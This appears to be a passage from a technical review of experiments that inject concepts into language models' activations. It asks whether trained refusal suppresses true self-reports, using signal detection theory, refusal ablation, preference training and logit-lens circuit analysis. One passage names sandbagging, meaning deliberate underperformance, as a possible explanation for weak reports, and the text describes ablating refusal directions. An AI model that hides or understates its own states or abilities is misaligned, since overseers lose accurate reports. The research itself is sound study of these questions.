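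Experimenters can also move the threshold by announcing a different share of injection trials in the prompt. In Laubrock's main experiments, language models responded to a stated base rate, but base models adjusted their answers too little and most post-trained models too much. In an injection experiment, researchers could announce 10%, 50% and 90% in turn to trace how hits and false alarms rise together, then check whether a model with refusal ablation falls on the same curve or above it.

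### How many control trials are enough?

If a model's true false-alarm rate is p, the probability of seeing no false alarms in N independent control trials is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the *rule of three*: after N clean control trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3/N, at 95% confidence. The upper limit on false alarms also sets a lower limit on d′. For a model with 10.8% hits, like Gemma at strength 2, the limits are:

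| Control trials, all clean | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | Lowest plausible d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | −0.59 |
| 100 | 3% | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.51 |
| 2,500 | 0.12% | 1.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2.19 |

(For ten trials the rule is too rough, so the table uses the exact limit of 26% instead of 30%. The limits on d′ treat the hit rate as known.)

A hundred control trials without a false alarm are enough to show that a model with 10.8% hits isn't guessing, but far too few to compare its sensitivity with another model's. When *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* repeated the ablation experiment in other models, it compared the scores for "yes" and "no" instead of sampling answers, and it used 500 injection trials but only ten control trials for each combination of layer and strength. If each control trial counts as a simple yes or no, ten without a false alarm can't rule out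 that the model does worse than chance.

About 2,500 control trials would probably settle the question for Gemma, if the equal-width assumption holds. If none produced a false alarm, the true rate would be below the break-even point. If the true rate were 0.5%, the trials would produce about a dozen false alarms. Control trials contain no injection, so they would not need to be repeated for each layer and strength.

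However, the limit applies only to the prompts in the batch. Repeating one question ten thousand times would measure the false-alarm rate for that question very precisely, but would not reveal that a variant like "Trial 30" makes Gemma report apples. It therefore seems better to spread the trials over many variants.

### A change that no threshold explains

*Latent Introspection* doesn't have to count false alarms at all, because it reads the probability of "yes" directly. Under the accurate description of the experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave these results:

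| Background | "Yes" on injection trials | "Yes" on control trials | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.13 | 2.81 |
| Explanatory document | 39.9% | 0.8% | 2.15 | 1.33 |

With the document, the model's answer depends much more on whether there was an injection. The document also lowered the criterion, but that can't explain the rise in "yes" answers. If the model had kept its sensitivity of 0.13 and only lowered its criterion until it said "yes" on 39.9% of injection trials, it would also have said "yes" on about 35% of control trials, but it did so on only 0.8%.

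These d′ values need some caution because they are calculated from mean probabilities, not counts of answers. The percentages average over nine concepts and ten versions of each steering vector. A mean of 39.9% could come from nine concepts near 40%, or from a few near 100% and the rest near zero, and a d′ calculated from means isn't the average of the separate d′ values. The usual error margins for counts don't apply either. Rounding also matters when the percentages are this small, since the published 0.3% and 0.2% are compatible with any d′ from 0 to about 0.27.

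None of this undermines the main contrast, which also holds without assuming bell curves. On the log-odds scale, the natural one for a model choosing between two words, the gap between injection and control trials grows from 0.4 to 4.4.

A low d′ therefore describes the answers under one prompt. It doesn't show that the activations lack the information.

### Denials that ignore the evidence

Unwillingness can also look like poor sensitivity, because a model may give a stock denial without using the evidence at all. This would violate signal detection theory's assumption that the responder always compares the evidence with a threshold, even if the threshold is very high.

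Suppose that the default Gemma model gives a stock denial on 83% of trials, whatever its activations contain, and that refusal ablation only removes these denials. The default model's hit and false alarm rates would then be 17% of the ablated model's, or 10.8% and 1.2%, giving a d′ of 1.0. Ablation would raise the measured d′ from 1.0 to 1.8, even though the model's information about the injection had not changed.

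This explanation can be tested. If the true false-alarm rate were 1.2%, a batch of 100 control trials would contain no false alarms 29% of the time, but finding none in 1,000 trials would practically rule out that rate. The batch that distinguishes a change in criterion from a change in sensitivity would therefore also test for a stock denial.

Laubrock found a comparable gap between the information in models' activations and their answers in his study of German texts. He trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property directly from the activations, on six base models and their post-trained versions. The probes separated human from AI texts well, but the models' answers did not, and post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity (d′) by a further 0.34 on average across model families. This shows that answers can become less sensitive while the activations still carry the information,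 although the task doesn't test introspection, since authorship is a property of the input.

Counting stock denials would be the most direct way to find them in injection experiments, but published scoring rules make this impossible because they group denials with other failures. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and its instructions for scoring detection allow only YES or NO. Evasive answers and gibberish both score NO. When the judge scores detection together with naming, a denial of having thoughts also scores NO, as it does in Lindsey's scoring. Lindsey's judge also checks whether each answer is coherent, and an answer that denies having mental states or the ability to introspect fails that check, as garbled text does.

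*Steering Awareness* (2025), which trains models to detect steering, uses a similar rule. A program searches each answer for 13 patterns that indicate a detection and 14 that indicate none, and counts the answer as "detected" if a positive pattern appears before any negative one. GPT-4o-mini then judges the answer separately, and the two methods agree more than 99% of the time. This suggests that they reliably recognise a claimed detection, but neither has a category for a model that declines to answer.

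Under the same rules, a refusal on a control trial counts as correct. A model that answered every question by saying it has no thoughts would score 0% on detection and a perfect 0% on false positives, the same as a model that checked carefully each time and found nothing.

Giving refusals their own category would separate unwillingness from inability. The judge would mark each answer as a claimed detection, a report of finding nothing, or a refusal to say either, and would count garbled answers separately because they usually mean that the injection was too strong. For example, two hypothetical models might each claim a detection on 11 of 100 injection trials. The first reports finding nothing on the remaining 89, while the second reports finding nothing on 6 and declines on 83. Current scoring gives both a detection rate of 11%, but the second model is right on 11 of the 17 trials where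 it gives a verdict.

That second figure can also mislead, because a model may decline more often on trials where it has little evidence. Researchers would need to publish the rate of declining separately for injection and control trials. A difference between the two rates would itself be evidence that the injection affects the answer. The judge would also need a rule for mixed answers, such as "I don't have thoughts the way humans do, but I notice nothing unusual". This answer includes a verdict, so it should probably count as a claim to have found nothing.

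The extra category would catch only open refusals, which may be rare in some models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* prints three of Gemma's failed answers, with "silk", "mirrors" and "irony" injected. All three begin with a statement that the model does not detect an injected thought, and none includes a claim that it has no thoughts to inspect. Three answers are a tiny sample, but if they are typical, any trained denial in Gemma takes the form of an ordinary "no", and better scoring of the text won't reveal it.

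### Measures that don't depend on saying "yes"

Reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" helps when a very reluctant model almost never says "yes", but it doesn't remove the reluctance. The probabilities come from the end of the network, so anything that blocks the information earlier will also lower the probability of "yes". The method requires access to at least the model's output probabilities, and it prevents the model from declining by starting the reply with "The answer is". A higher probability of "yes" shows only that the injection influenced the answer, and some other disturbance might have had the same effect.

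Forced identification skips the yes-or-no decision because the researchers write the "yes" for the model. In a test with 100 concepts in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma named the right concept 57.7% of the time with the "yes" written for it, but spontaneously claimed a detection on only 39.5% of trials. So on at least 18% of trials, it could apparently have named a concept that it would not have reported.

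That gap doesn't reliably measure the share of detections that reluctance hides, because naming is easier than detecting. The steering vector itself pushes the model towards the right word, and the prefilled "yes" leaves a blank where that word easily fits.

Detection and forced identification also respond differently to the same changes. Gemma's detection rate is highest when the injection goes into the middle layers, while forced identification keeps improving towards the late layers, close to where the model chooses its words. In another experiment, the researchers reset a group of internal features to their values without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, but forced identification fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Forced identification is good evidence that the concept is present in the activations, but rather weak evidence that the model has detected an injection.

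In the December 2025 post *Introspection via localization*, Godet, a physicist at the CNRS in Paris, asks the model where the injection is instead of what it is. The prompt contains five numbered sentences, and the steering vector acts on the tokens of only one. The model's reply is prefilled with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE", and the model chooses the next token, the sentence number. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. The vector is no longer active when the model answers, and it represents a concept such as an animal or a colour, not a number, so it has no obvious way to bias the model towards a particular sentence number.

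In signal detection theory, a forced choice like this has no threshold for "yes", because the model picks the sentence with the most evidence of an injection, however weak that evidence is. A fixed preference for one position can't raise accuracy above chance. Godet injects the same concept into each of the five sentences in turn, so a model that always answered "1" would be right exactly once in five trials.

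He tested open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, using 500 predictions for each, and found that accuracy rises above chance at around one billion parameters and improves with size. Gemma 3 27B got 49 of 50 predictions right (98%) with an injection at layer 18 of 62. That was the best layer in a sweep, so the figure is probably a little too high. Taken at face value, 98% corresponds to a d′ of about 3.6, twice the value for Gemma's yes-or-no answers after refusal ablation.

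Incoherence or a general bias towards "yes" can't produce high accuracy on this task, which Godet says there is no way to fake. But the model can compare the five sentences, which is easier than judging whether a single state is abnormal, and it may only need to find the one that stands out. A reader of the post asked Qwen 2.5 14B which sentence was the most abstract, without mentioning injected thoughts, and reported results at least as good as with the original question. The reader suspected that this was because the vectors contrast specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". Godet replied that an injected thought might well seem more abstract to the model. When he asked which sentence the model preferred, accuracy fell to chance, so the model doesn't simply pick the steered sentence whatever the question. The task shows that the model can use a difference in its activations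 to answer a suitable question, but not that it recognises the difference as an injection.

Godet suggests that verbalization may be the bottleneck in Lindsey's experiment, because the model must be willing to report an injection as well as able to detect it. The contrast between 98% and 39.5% in Gemma seems to support him, but the two results come from different vectors, strengths and layers (layer 18 for the 98%, layer 37 for the 39.5%). A fair comparison would give the model both tasks with identical injections. If it found the right sentence nearly every time at a setting where it almost never claimed a detection, a lack of information in the activations would no longer plausibly explain its "no".

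## Does trained refusal suppress true self-reports?

If Gemma can locate an injection that it hardly ever reports, something may be suppressing the report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* proposes that the cause is trained refusal. On this hypothesis, a model that learns to refuse certain requests during post-training also learns to deny having thoughts or internal states, so it denies noticing an injection even when it has detected one.

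If trained refusal suppresses true self-reports, weakening it should make "yes" answers much more common on injection trials and only slightly more common on control trials. A model that had merely become more willing to talk about an inner life would say "yes" more often on both.

### Claude models with less training to refuse

Lindsey's comparison of Claude models offers some early evidence. He tested released models alongside unreleased "helpful-only" variants, which share pretrained base models with the released versions but were post-trained differently, to avoid refusals. Some of the older released models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises at all, and the helpful-only variants did better. Lindsey takes this as a sign that post-training can affect how well models show an underlying ability.

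On the injected-thoughts test, the helpful-only variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3, which were trained to avoid refusals, had success rates significantly above their false-positive rates. But some helpful-only variants, unlike the released models, also had many false positives. The helpful-only Opus 4 often reported injected thoughts when there were none, most often about apples or elephants. The released Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which did not have this training, performed best overall.

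This evidence for the hypothesis is mixed, and the comparison is confounded. Helpful-only post-training also puts less emphasis on honesty and harmlessness, so the extra false positives could come from weaker honesty training rather than the lack of refusals. Lindsey warns that many factors differ between his models. His summary score also penalizes models that say "yes" freely. It subtracts the false-positive rate from the success rate, but a false positive counts whatever concept the model names, while a success counts only if the model names the right one.

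Results from pretrained base models rule out the simplest explanation, that pretraining creates the ability and post-training only hides it. The base models that Lindsey tested generally had fairly high false-positive rates, and none scored above zero after those were subtracted. Gemma's base version also can't distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. Post-training therefore seems to have opposing effects, making the model's answers depend on the injection but also making the model less likely to say "yes".

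### Removing refusal from Gemma

Refusal ablation allows a tighter comparison, because it takes a single post-trained model and removes only the refusal component of its activations. Besides the detection and false-positive rates for Gemma 3 27B at strength 2, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports how often the model also named the concept correctly:

| | Default model | After refusal ablation |
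|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Detection with correct naming | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| False positives | 0.0% | 7.3% |

The pattern fits the prediction. If an experiment had equal numbers of injection and control trials, about 90% of the altered model's claims to have detected something would be correct. The hypothesis doesn't require sensitivity (d′) to rise, because a model that withholds reports will look like one with a high threshold for saying "yes".

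The default model named the right concept in 43% of its detections and the altered model in 38%, while the number of detections rose sixfold. This is only limited evidence that the extra detections are as good as the original ones, because the default model names the right concept more than half the time at strength 4 when researchers write the "yes" for it. A model that said "yes" for no good reason might therefore still name many of the concepts correctly, as long as the steering vector was pushing it towards the right word.

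### How much of the gain depends on the injection strength?

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* runs its ablation comparison at strength 2 because the altered model starts to lose coherence at higher strengths. This is sensible, since an incoherent model can't report anything, but it means the headline comparison uses a strength that suits the altered model while the default model is far from its best. The paper uses strength 4 for most of its other experiments because Gemma's rate of detection with correct naming is highest there.

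At strength 4, the default model detects 38.2% of injections, still without false positives. If the models are compared at the study's preferred strengths, 4 for the default model and 2 for the altered one, the gain in detection shrinks from 53 percentage points to about 26, or from about 46 to 18 after subtracting false positives. At those strengths, the default model has a higher d′ than the altered model unless the default model's true false-positive rate is above about 1.75%.

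The gap between the default and altered models may nearly disappear when we count only detections where the model also names the right concept. At strength 4, the default model has a detection rate of 38.2%. When it claims a detection, it names the right concept between 47% and 66% of the time, and does better on concepts it detects more often. It therefore both detects and correctly names the concept about 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 24.1% for the altered model at strength 2.

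Suppression concerns what a model does with the evidence it has, so the fair test gives both versions equally strong evidence. On that test, the default model does much worse. Comparing each version's best result shows how far the default model's best falls short of what Gemma can do, and by that measure refusal ablation adds a good deal less. The default model's reluctance is also not absolute, since a stronger injection overcomes it on many trials, raising the model's result from 10.8% to 38.2%.

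At high strengths, garbled answers complicate any comparison because they score as "no". A falling detection rate in the altered model could mean that it no longer detects the injection or only that it no longer writes coherent sentences.

### Are the injections the same?

The two versions of Gemma received different injections, even at the same nominal strength, because *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* always computes steering vectors from the model variant that will receive them. After ablation, the request "Tell me about bread" produces somewhat different activations, and so a somewhat different vector for bread. The new vector could be longer, and since the strength multiplies the vector's length, strength 2 would then disturb the altered model more. The new vector could also point in a direction that is easier to detect.

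Recomputing the vectors makes sense because a vector from the default model may represent the concept less well in the altered model, which would make failures hard to interpret. But the experiment then changes both the model and the injection.

A difference in length alone probably can't explain the result. Doubling the strength from 2 to 4 brings the default model to 38.2%, well short of 63.8%, so even vectors twice as long would account for only about half of the gain. A change in direction is harder to rule out, because Gemma detects some concepts far more easily than others, and a small change might turn a hard vector into an easier one. Injecting both sets of vectors into both versions of the model would settle this and take little work.

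*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* looked for the direction that best separates the average easily detected concept from the average poorly detected one. The main axis along which the concept vectors vary is almost identical to that direction (a cosine of 0.97, where 1 would mean identical) and almost at right angles to the refusal direction (a cosine of −0.09). So concepts are not hard to detect simply because their vectors contain a lot of refusal, and removing refusal from the vectors probably would not make them easy to detect. This result and the finding that the detection circuit survives refusal ablation both fit the idea that refusal affects the model's report and not the evidence behind it.

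### Five models and a random direction

Any change to a model's activations might make it behave oddly, including by answering "yes" more often. To test this, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also removed a random direction matched in size to the refusal direction. In most settings, the difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate then stayed at the default level or fell below it. General damage to the model is therefore a poor explanation for the gain from removing the refusal direction.

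The study ran this control in a comparison of five models with 8 to 32 billion parameters: Gemma 3 27B, Ministral-8B, Yi-1.5-9B, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. It again subtracted false positives from detections. The gain from refusal ablation at each model's most favourable layer and strength ranged from 14.6 percentage points in OLMo to 58.2 in Gemma.

These are peak gains, and typical ones are much smaller. At strength 2, the average gain was 32.9 points in Gemma and negligible in OLMo. The highest of many noisy results also tends to overstate the true effect. With only ten control trials per setting, a single false positive could shift a result by ten points, which is most of OLMo's peak gain. Gemma's gain is too large to explain this way.

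This comparison uses the scores for "Yes" and "No" instead of written answers, which avoids the judge's errors but drops the requirement that the answer make sense. OLMo's peak occurred at strength 8, the highest the study used for this model elsewhere, and a model that prefers "Yes" at that strength might still be unable to write a coherent report. Even for Gemma, the two methods give somewhat different results. At the same layer and strength, the gain is 58.2 points here and about 46 in the main experiment, although the two experiments also applied the ablation differently.

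The random direction is a limited control because most random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions probably have little to do with the model's behaviour. A harder test would remove another direction that matters for behaviour, such as one for formality or caution. If that raised detection just as much, the increase would not be specific to removing refusal.

### Teaching a model to affirm inner states

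A second experiment in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* targets the denial itself. The researchers gave the post-trained versions of the same five models a short round of preference training, which changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. For each model, they repeated the training with five datasets of about 1,000 pairs each and kept the settings fixed, so only the content of the pairs differed.

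| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Effect on the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Affirms emotions or experiences in the first person | Gives a standard denial ("As an LLM, I don't have...") | Better in four of five models, with false positives near zero |
| Affirms something that plays the same role as a human feeling | Stresses that an AI is unlike humans | Better in all five models, with false positives near zero |
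| Expresses surprise, awe or delight | Is flat and competent | More detections, but a steep rise in false positives |
| Is tentative ("I think", "perhaps") | Is firm | No effect |
| Comes from a general-purpose preference dataset | Comes from the same dataset | Less consistent than with the affirming pairs |

The gains were largest in Gemma and Qwen2.5-14B and smallest in OLMo, and the one exception in the first row was Ministral-8B.

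The contrast between the datasets matters more than any single row. Replacing denials with affirmations helped most reliably, as the hypothesis predicts. The emotive and tentative pairs test two other explanations. Gemma tends to gush when it detects an injection. With "trees" injected, it called the experience incredible and astounding before naming the concept. The emotive pairs therefore test whether a more excitable voice is enough to produce detections. Training on them made the model claim detections on control trials as well. The tentative pairs test whether the model detects something but its habit of giving firm answers turns a weak impression into a flat "no". Training on them had no effect. The rejected answers in the tentative pairs included both firm affirmations and firm denials, so that the training would change the model's certainty and not its views about inner states.

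These training pairs are ordinary text about inner states. They contain no examples of what an injection does to the model's activations, and no information about which later trials will include one. If the trained model distinguishes injection trials from control trials better than before, the injection must already have left a usable trace. The training may have allowed that trace to affect the answer, or it may have changed how the network uses it.

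One result from the experiment fits the hypothesis less well. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data, without the contrast between better and worse answers, did not reproduce the gain and often led the model to claim detections indiscriminately. If a habit of denial were the only thing preventing accurate reports, we would expect either method of breaking the habit to work. Apparently a model can learn to stop denying detections without learning to base its answer on whether an injection occurred.

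Training a model to affirm inner states may also change more than its reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compares its affirming pairs to the consciousness-affirming dataset in *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), by Chua and colleagues, which is about the preferences that emerge in models that claim to be conscious. If such training gives a model new preferences, the model that takes the injection test differs from the original in more than its tendency to deny inner states. Its conception of its own character may also have changed, which could affect how it answers questions about injected thoughts. The low false-positive rates show that the trained model doesn't report injected thoughts indiscriminately, but they don't show that it differs from the original only in being more candid.

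### Is refusal the same thing as denial?

The ablation and the preference training target different things. The ablation removes a direction related to refusing requests, and a request for dangerous instructions has little in common with a question about injected thoughts. The hypothesis links them through the assumption that a model denies having thoughts through the same mechanism it uses to refuse requests. The gain after ablation supports this assumption only indirectly. It would be more direct to count how often the model denies having internal states before and after the ablation, and to check whether the new detections come from trials that used to end in such a denial.

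The failed answers in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describe inner states instead of denying them. With "silk" injected, the default Gemma describes itself as "very curious about this experiment" and describes how the moment feels. With "irony" injected, it describes feeling "a bit like a character in a philosophical joke" because of the task. A model that had learned never to claim internal states would be unlikely to produce these answers. Gemma never detects either concept at strength 4, so the answers may fail for some other reason, such as weak evidence. Still, they suggest that Gemma's reluctance may be narrower than a general denial of internal states, and may apply to the specific and rather strange claim that someone has tampered with its mind.

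The source of the reluctance is also uncertain. *Latent Introspection* lists three possible causes of the weak reports in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B but tests none. Post-training may have penalised claims to unusual abilities. Pretraining may have taught the model that AI assistants don't have access to their own states, or that claims of introspection are unlikely to appear in a text. The question may also be so unfamiliar that the model defaults to a cautious "no". In their write-up of the same work, vgel and colleagues call trained denial and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) appealing explanations, but they don't claim to have found the mechanism.

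*Latent Introspection* recommends comparing base and post-trained versions of the same model as the most direct test. When Gemma is compared this way, the base version gives many false positives, so pretraining did not leave it with a strong default "no". Something in post-training made the model reluctant to say "yes", but this reluctance isn't necessarily a form of refusal. It could also be good calibration, because "no" is the correct answer on a control trial and the base model gets it wrong almost half the time.

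### When denial goes and detection doesn't improve

Removing the denial doesn't always help. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected emotional states instead of everyday concepts, including a direction that earlier researchers had linked to pain. He added this direction to a model's activations while the model did a neutral task, then asked whether anything had changed and had it choose between pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, and nothing. For some tests, he used an adapter that the earlier researchers had trained to stop the model from denying feelings.

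The adapter changed Qwen2.5-7B's answers substantially, but it seems to have replaced one stock answer with another. With a prompt in the style of the concept-injection experiments, the unmodified model never chose the option for a pattern without emotional character. With the adapter, it chose that option on 90% to 96% of trials in every condition, including the control condition without an injection, and it never named pain. An evaluator who counted only claims of a change on injection trials would have seen a large improvement.

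The activations still contained the information: just before the model's report, a simple classifier could use them to distinguish injected pain from injected sadness almost perfectly, with or without the adapter. Ferrara's result therefore shows that something besides trained denial helped keep the information out of this model's answer, not that the model had nothing to report.

Results from the larger Qwen2.5-32B support the hypothesis slightly more. Without an adapter, the model said that nothing had changed in all 17,640 of its reports. With one, it still never named pain, but it was slightly sensitive to injections of random directions. At medium and high strengths, it reported a non-emotional pattern 7 to 13 percentage points more often when the injected state was present in the earlier conversation than when it saw only the text it had written under the injection. This looks like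 weak detection without identification, and it appeared only once the denial was gone. However, the model also gave the same answer on 71% of control trials with that wording, so it is a poor detector in practice.

Several differences could explain why Ferrara found so little detection where *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found a lot. His models had to answer in a fixed format, and a fixed format also suppressed detection in Gemma. The word "pain" may also be a poor description of the injected state. In Llama-3.1-8B, the injection made the model's text self-deprecating, with words like "guilty" and "stupid", and none of the 160 test completions contained a word for physical pain. But a poor label would explain only why the models failed to name the state. It wouldn't explain why Qwen2.5-7B, with the adapter, detected none of the injected emotions better than its own text allowed.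 The timing of the question is a less likely explanation, since keeping the injection on during the question and the answer changed little at the strength the earlier researchers had used.

Model size and family don't easily explain the difference. Qwen2.5-14B is between Ferrara's two Qwen models in size, yet it was among the models that gained most from preference training on affirming pairs. The kind of training may matter more. The adapter's effect on the 7B model resembles the failure of supervised fine-tuning in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, where the model also learned to claim a change whether or not there was one. Testing the affirming preference pairs and the pain adapter on the same model, with the same injections and question, would show whether the results differ because of how the denial is removed.

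Refusal may even help with some kinds of self-knowledge. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, found that refusal ablation left six models almost unable to tell which earlier answers were their own, although removing a random direction caused part of the same loss in four of them. The models' correct answers in this test seem to have depended on refusal, so an evaluator who tested only the ablated versions would have missed an ability that the default models had.

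## Where inside the model is the detection signal lost?

Ferrara could read injected emotions from a model's activations even though the model never named them. A result like this shows that the network contains information missing from the answer, but it doesn't show where that information is lost or whether the later layers ever used it. To find out, researchers have read a provisional answer from each layer and reset parts of the network to see which ones the answer depends on.

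### Reading an answer from the middle of the network

To turn the activations after the last layer into scores for the possible next tokens, a language model rescales them (the final layer normalization) and multiplies them by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which holds a set of weights for every token. The *logit lens*, which a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same two steps to the activations h_ℓ after an earlier layer ℓ:

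scores at layer ℓ = W_U · LayerNorm(h_ℓ)

Turning these scores into probabilities gives roughly the answer the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. These probabilities may be unreliable because training fits only the last layer to this readout, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that readings from early layers may be noisy. Comparing injection and control trials at the same layer is safer, since any distortion should affect both similarly.

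*Latent Introspection* applied the logit lens to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with the steering vector active only while the model cached the first turn of the conversation. It added up the probabilities of several forms of "yes", including the Chinese 是, because the most probable form in a middle layer may differ from the one the model finally writes.

The concepts were injected into layers 21 to 42, but the probability of "yes" did not differ between injection and control trials until about layer 48. On injection trials it approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, where the gap was widest, then fell sharply in the last two or three of the 64 layers. The pattern was similar across prompts, so even when an injection barely changed the final answer, layers shortly before the last could show a clear difference.

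The study shows that the detection signal fades between layers 60 and 64, but it doesn't show why, because it didn't intervene on the layers after 60. Those layers may hide a correct judgement or correct a crude early leaning. Since they are part of how the model computes any answer, a reading near 100% at layer 60 isn't enough to conclude that the model knows about the injection.

### How much do the layers reveal about the concept?

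The readings of "yes" don't show whether the network still carries the injected concept. For that, *Latent Introspection* used its test with a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and calculated the mutual information between the injected concept i and the predicted concept j:

I = Σ P(i, j) · log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j))]

The sum runs over all pairs of injected and predicted concepts. P(i, j) is how often a pair occurs, and P(i) · P(j) is how often it would occur if the prediction did not depend on the injection. A model that always picked "programming" would be right one time in nine but would score zero, because its answer would be the same whatever concept was injected.

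The scores of 0.61 bits under the accurate framing without a document and 1.05 bits with the explanatory document come from layer 62, before the drop in the late layers. The highest score was 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits, with the poetic framing and the history of human introspection. At 0.61 bits, knowing the prediction leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among six equally likely concepts. The equivalent is four or five concepts at 1.05 bits and three at 1.66 bits.

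The lowest score among the 24 prompts was 0.52 bits, so some trace of the concept survived under all of them, but how easily it could be read varied a lot. With the accurate framing and the explanatory document, the model picked "death" on only 5.9% of the trials where it was the injected concept, less often than it picked "death" across all trials (10.7%). With the highest-scoring prompt, it picked "death" correctly 89% of the time. Reading an earlier layer avoids the effect of the last layers, but not the effect of the prompt.

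Mutual information also falls sharply in the last two layers, which is hard to explain if a trained denial is all that blocks the report. The researchers removed the "no injection" option from the list before the calculation and rescaled the other nine, so a simple shift towards "no injection" would leave the score unchanged. Something in the last layers seems to blur the differences between the concepts themselves.

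The signal falls similarly in the late layers of the two larger models in the study. The researchers recovered at most 0.92 bits from Llama-3.3-70B and 1.19 bits from Qwen2.5-72B, both at layer 78 of 80.

### A trace is not yet a recognition

Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B under more natural conditions. They let the models write full answers, then examined the injection trials on which a model coherently denied detecting anything. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was far higher than on control trials, but it fell again in the late layers. They report the rise as often 10 to 1,000 times in the main text and a million times or more in an appendix, so its size is unclear, though the direction is the same in both.

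They also asked plain questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole. For these questions, the injection mostly lowered the ratio of "yes" to "no" or left it unchanged, so an injection does not produce the hidden leaning towards "yes" for every question.

Lederman and Mahowald objected to the test with nine concepts because a readable trace isn't necessarily one the model recognizes. That objection partly applies here. It applies somewhat less to the yes-or-no readings, because they measure a leaning towards an answer to the actual question and not just a trace of bread or death. But the researcher still chooses where to look and which words to look for, and a leaning that appears at layer 60 may not influence later layers.

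A signal can also fail to reach the answer because too few layers remain to process it. In the localization experiments of *Detecting the Disturbance*, where a model must say which sentence contains the injection, attention heads (the components that bring in information from earlier positions) located the right sentence with 100% accuracy at layer 3. But the logit lens showed the correct answer emerging only gradually, between layers 4 and 20. An injection at a late layer may therefore leave a clear trace that the model has too few layers left to turn into an answer. This would fit Lindsey's finding that concepts injected at very late layers can appear in the text without the model recognizing an injected thought.

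A logit-lens reading can also mislead in the other direction if it is taken at too early a layer. In a model that *Steering Awareness* trained to report steering, the injection at first lowered the probability of detection. That probability recovered over the next six layers and exceeded its normal level by layer 34. Someone who read only the injection layer would have concluded that steering made the model less likely to notice it.

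### How Gemma arrives at "No"

To show that the answer depends on a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the answer changes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* did this in Gemma 3 27B, with concepts injected at layer 37 of 62.

Each layer of the model contains an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the activations at each position separately. One layer at a time, the researchers replaced the MLP's output on injection trials with its average output without an injection. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP lowered the detection rate the most, from 39.0% to 24.2%. Removing whole attention layers had little effect.

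Attention may matter more than this suggests. Several attention layers could carry the same information, so that removing any one changes little, and the researchers call attention's role unclear. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) instead traces detection to a small circuit of individual attention heads, which recurs in three model families. The circuit in Gemma may therefore be one of several ways to do the task, or part of a larger mechanism.

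*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used transcoders to look inside the MLPs. These are separate networks that imitate an MLP by splitting its work into features, about 262,000 per layer. Each feature responds to some pattern in the activations and adds its own direction to the residual stream. Two groups of these features mattered for detection.

The researchers ranked all features by how strongly each pushes the answer towards "No" and away from "Yes", and called the top 200 *gate features*. In ordinary text, the highest-ranked gate is most active just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no" or "Heck no". In the injection test, it is most active when there is no injection and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger. Reversing the steering vector also reduces its activity, so a graph of its activity against injection strength looks like an upside-down V.

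A single feature can't produce this shape, because it computes a weighted sum of its inputs and stays at zero until the sum is large enough. Moving the input steadily in one direction can make the feature's activation rise or fall, but not rise and then fall. The researchers therefore looked for earlier features that each respond to a disturbance in one direction and suppress the gates. They found hundreds of thousands of these *evidence carriers*, most common in layer 38, immediately after the injection. Some relate to a particular concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds when "granite" is injected. Others are general, including several related to interjections.

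Roughly, an injection in Gemma activates many evidence carriers, each of which slightly suppresses the gates. If the gates are suppressed enough, "No" loses its advantage and the model can report a detection. The researchers tested this by resetting features in injection trials to their values without an injection, and by copying their values from injection trials into trials without one.

| Features | Detection after a reset on injection trials | Detection after copying into trials without an injection |
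|---|---|---|
| 200 gates | Falls from 39.5% to 10.1% | Up to 25.1% |
| 441,000 evidence carriers | Falls from 38.6% to 13.8% | About 10.5% |
| 200 features that most promote "Yes" | No meaningful change | Near zero |

The fall to 10.1% is not very surprising, because the researchers chose the gates for promoting "No", and restoring a strong push towards "No" should produce more of that answer. The rest of the table is more informative, because it shows that the features that promote "Yes" don't matter. They should matter if detection worked by adding a push towards "Yes". The injection therefore seems to work mainly by removing the push towards "No".

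The 25.1% comes from trials without an injection, so all of those detections are false. With the gates off, the model claims to notice something whether or not anything is there. Switching them off would therefore be a bad way to elicit introspection, because what matters is whether the gates respond to the injection. In signal detection theory terms, the carriers supply evidence, and the gates help set how much evidence the model needs before it says "yes".

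The circuit also helps explain some failures. When the researchers reset all the evidence carriers, the top gate's activity roughly doubled, both for "trees", which Gemma detects 97% of the time, and for "monuments", which it never detects. The carriers were therefore already suppressing the gate for "monuments", but not enough for the model to report the injection. Since the model had some evidence of the injection, its failure looks more like the result of a high threshold than of a complete lack of information.

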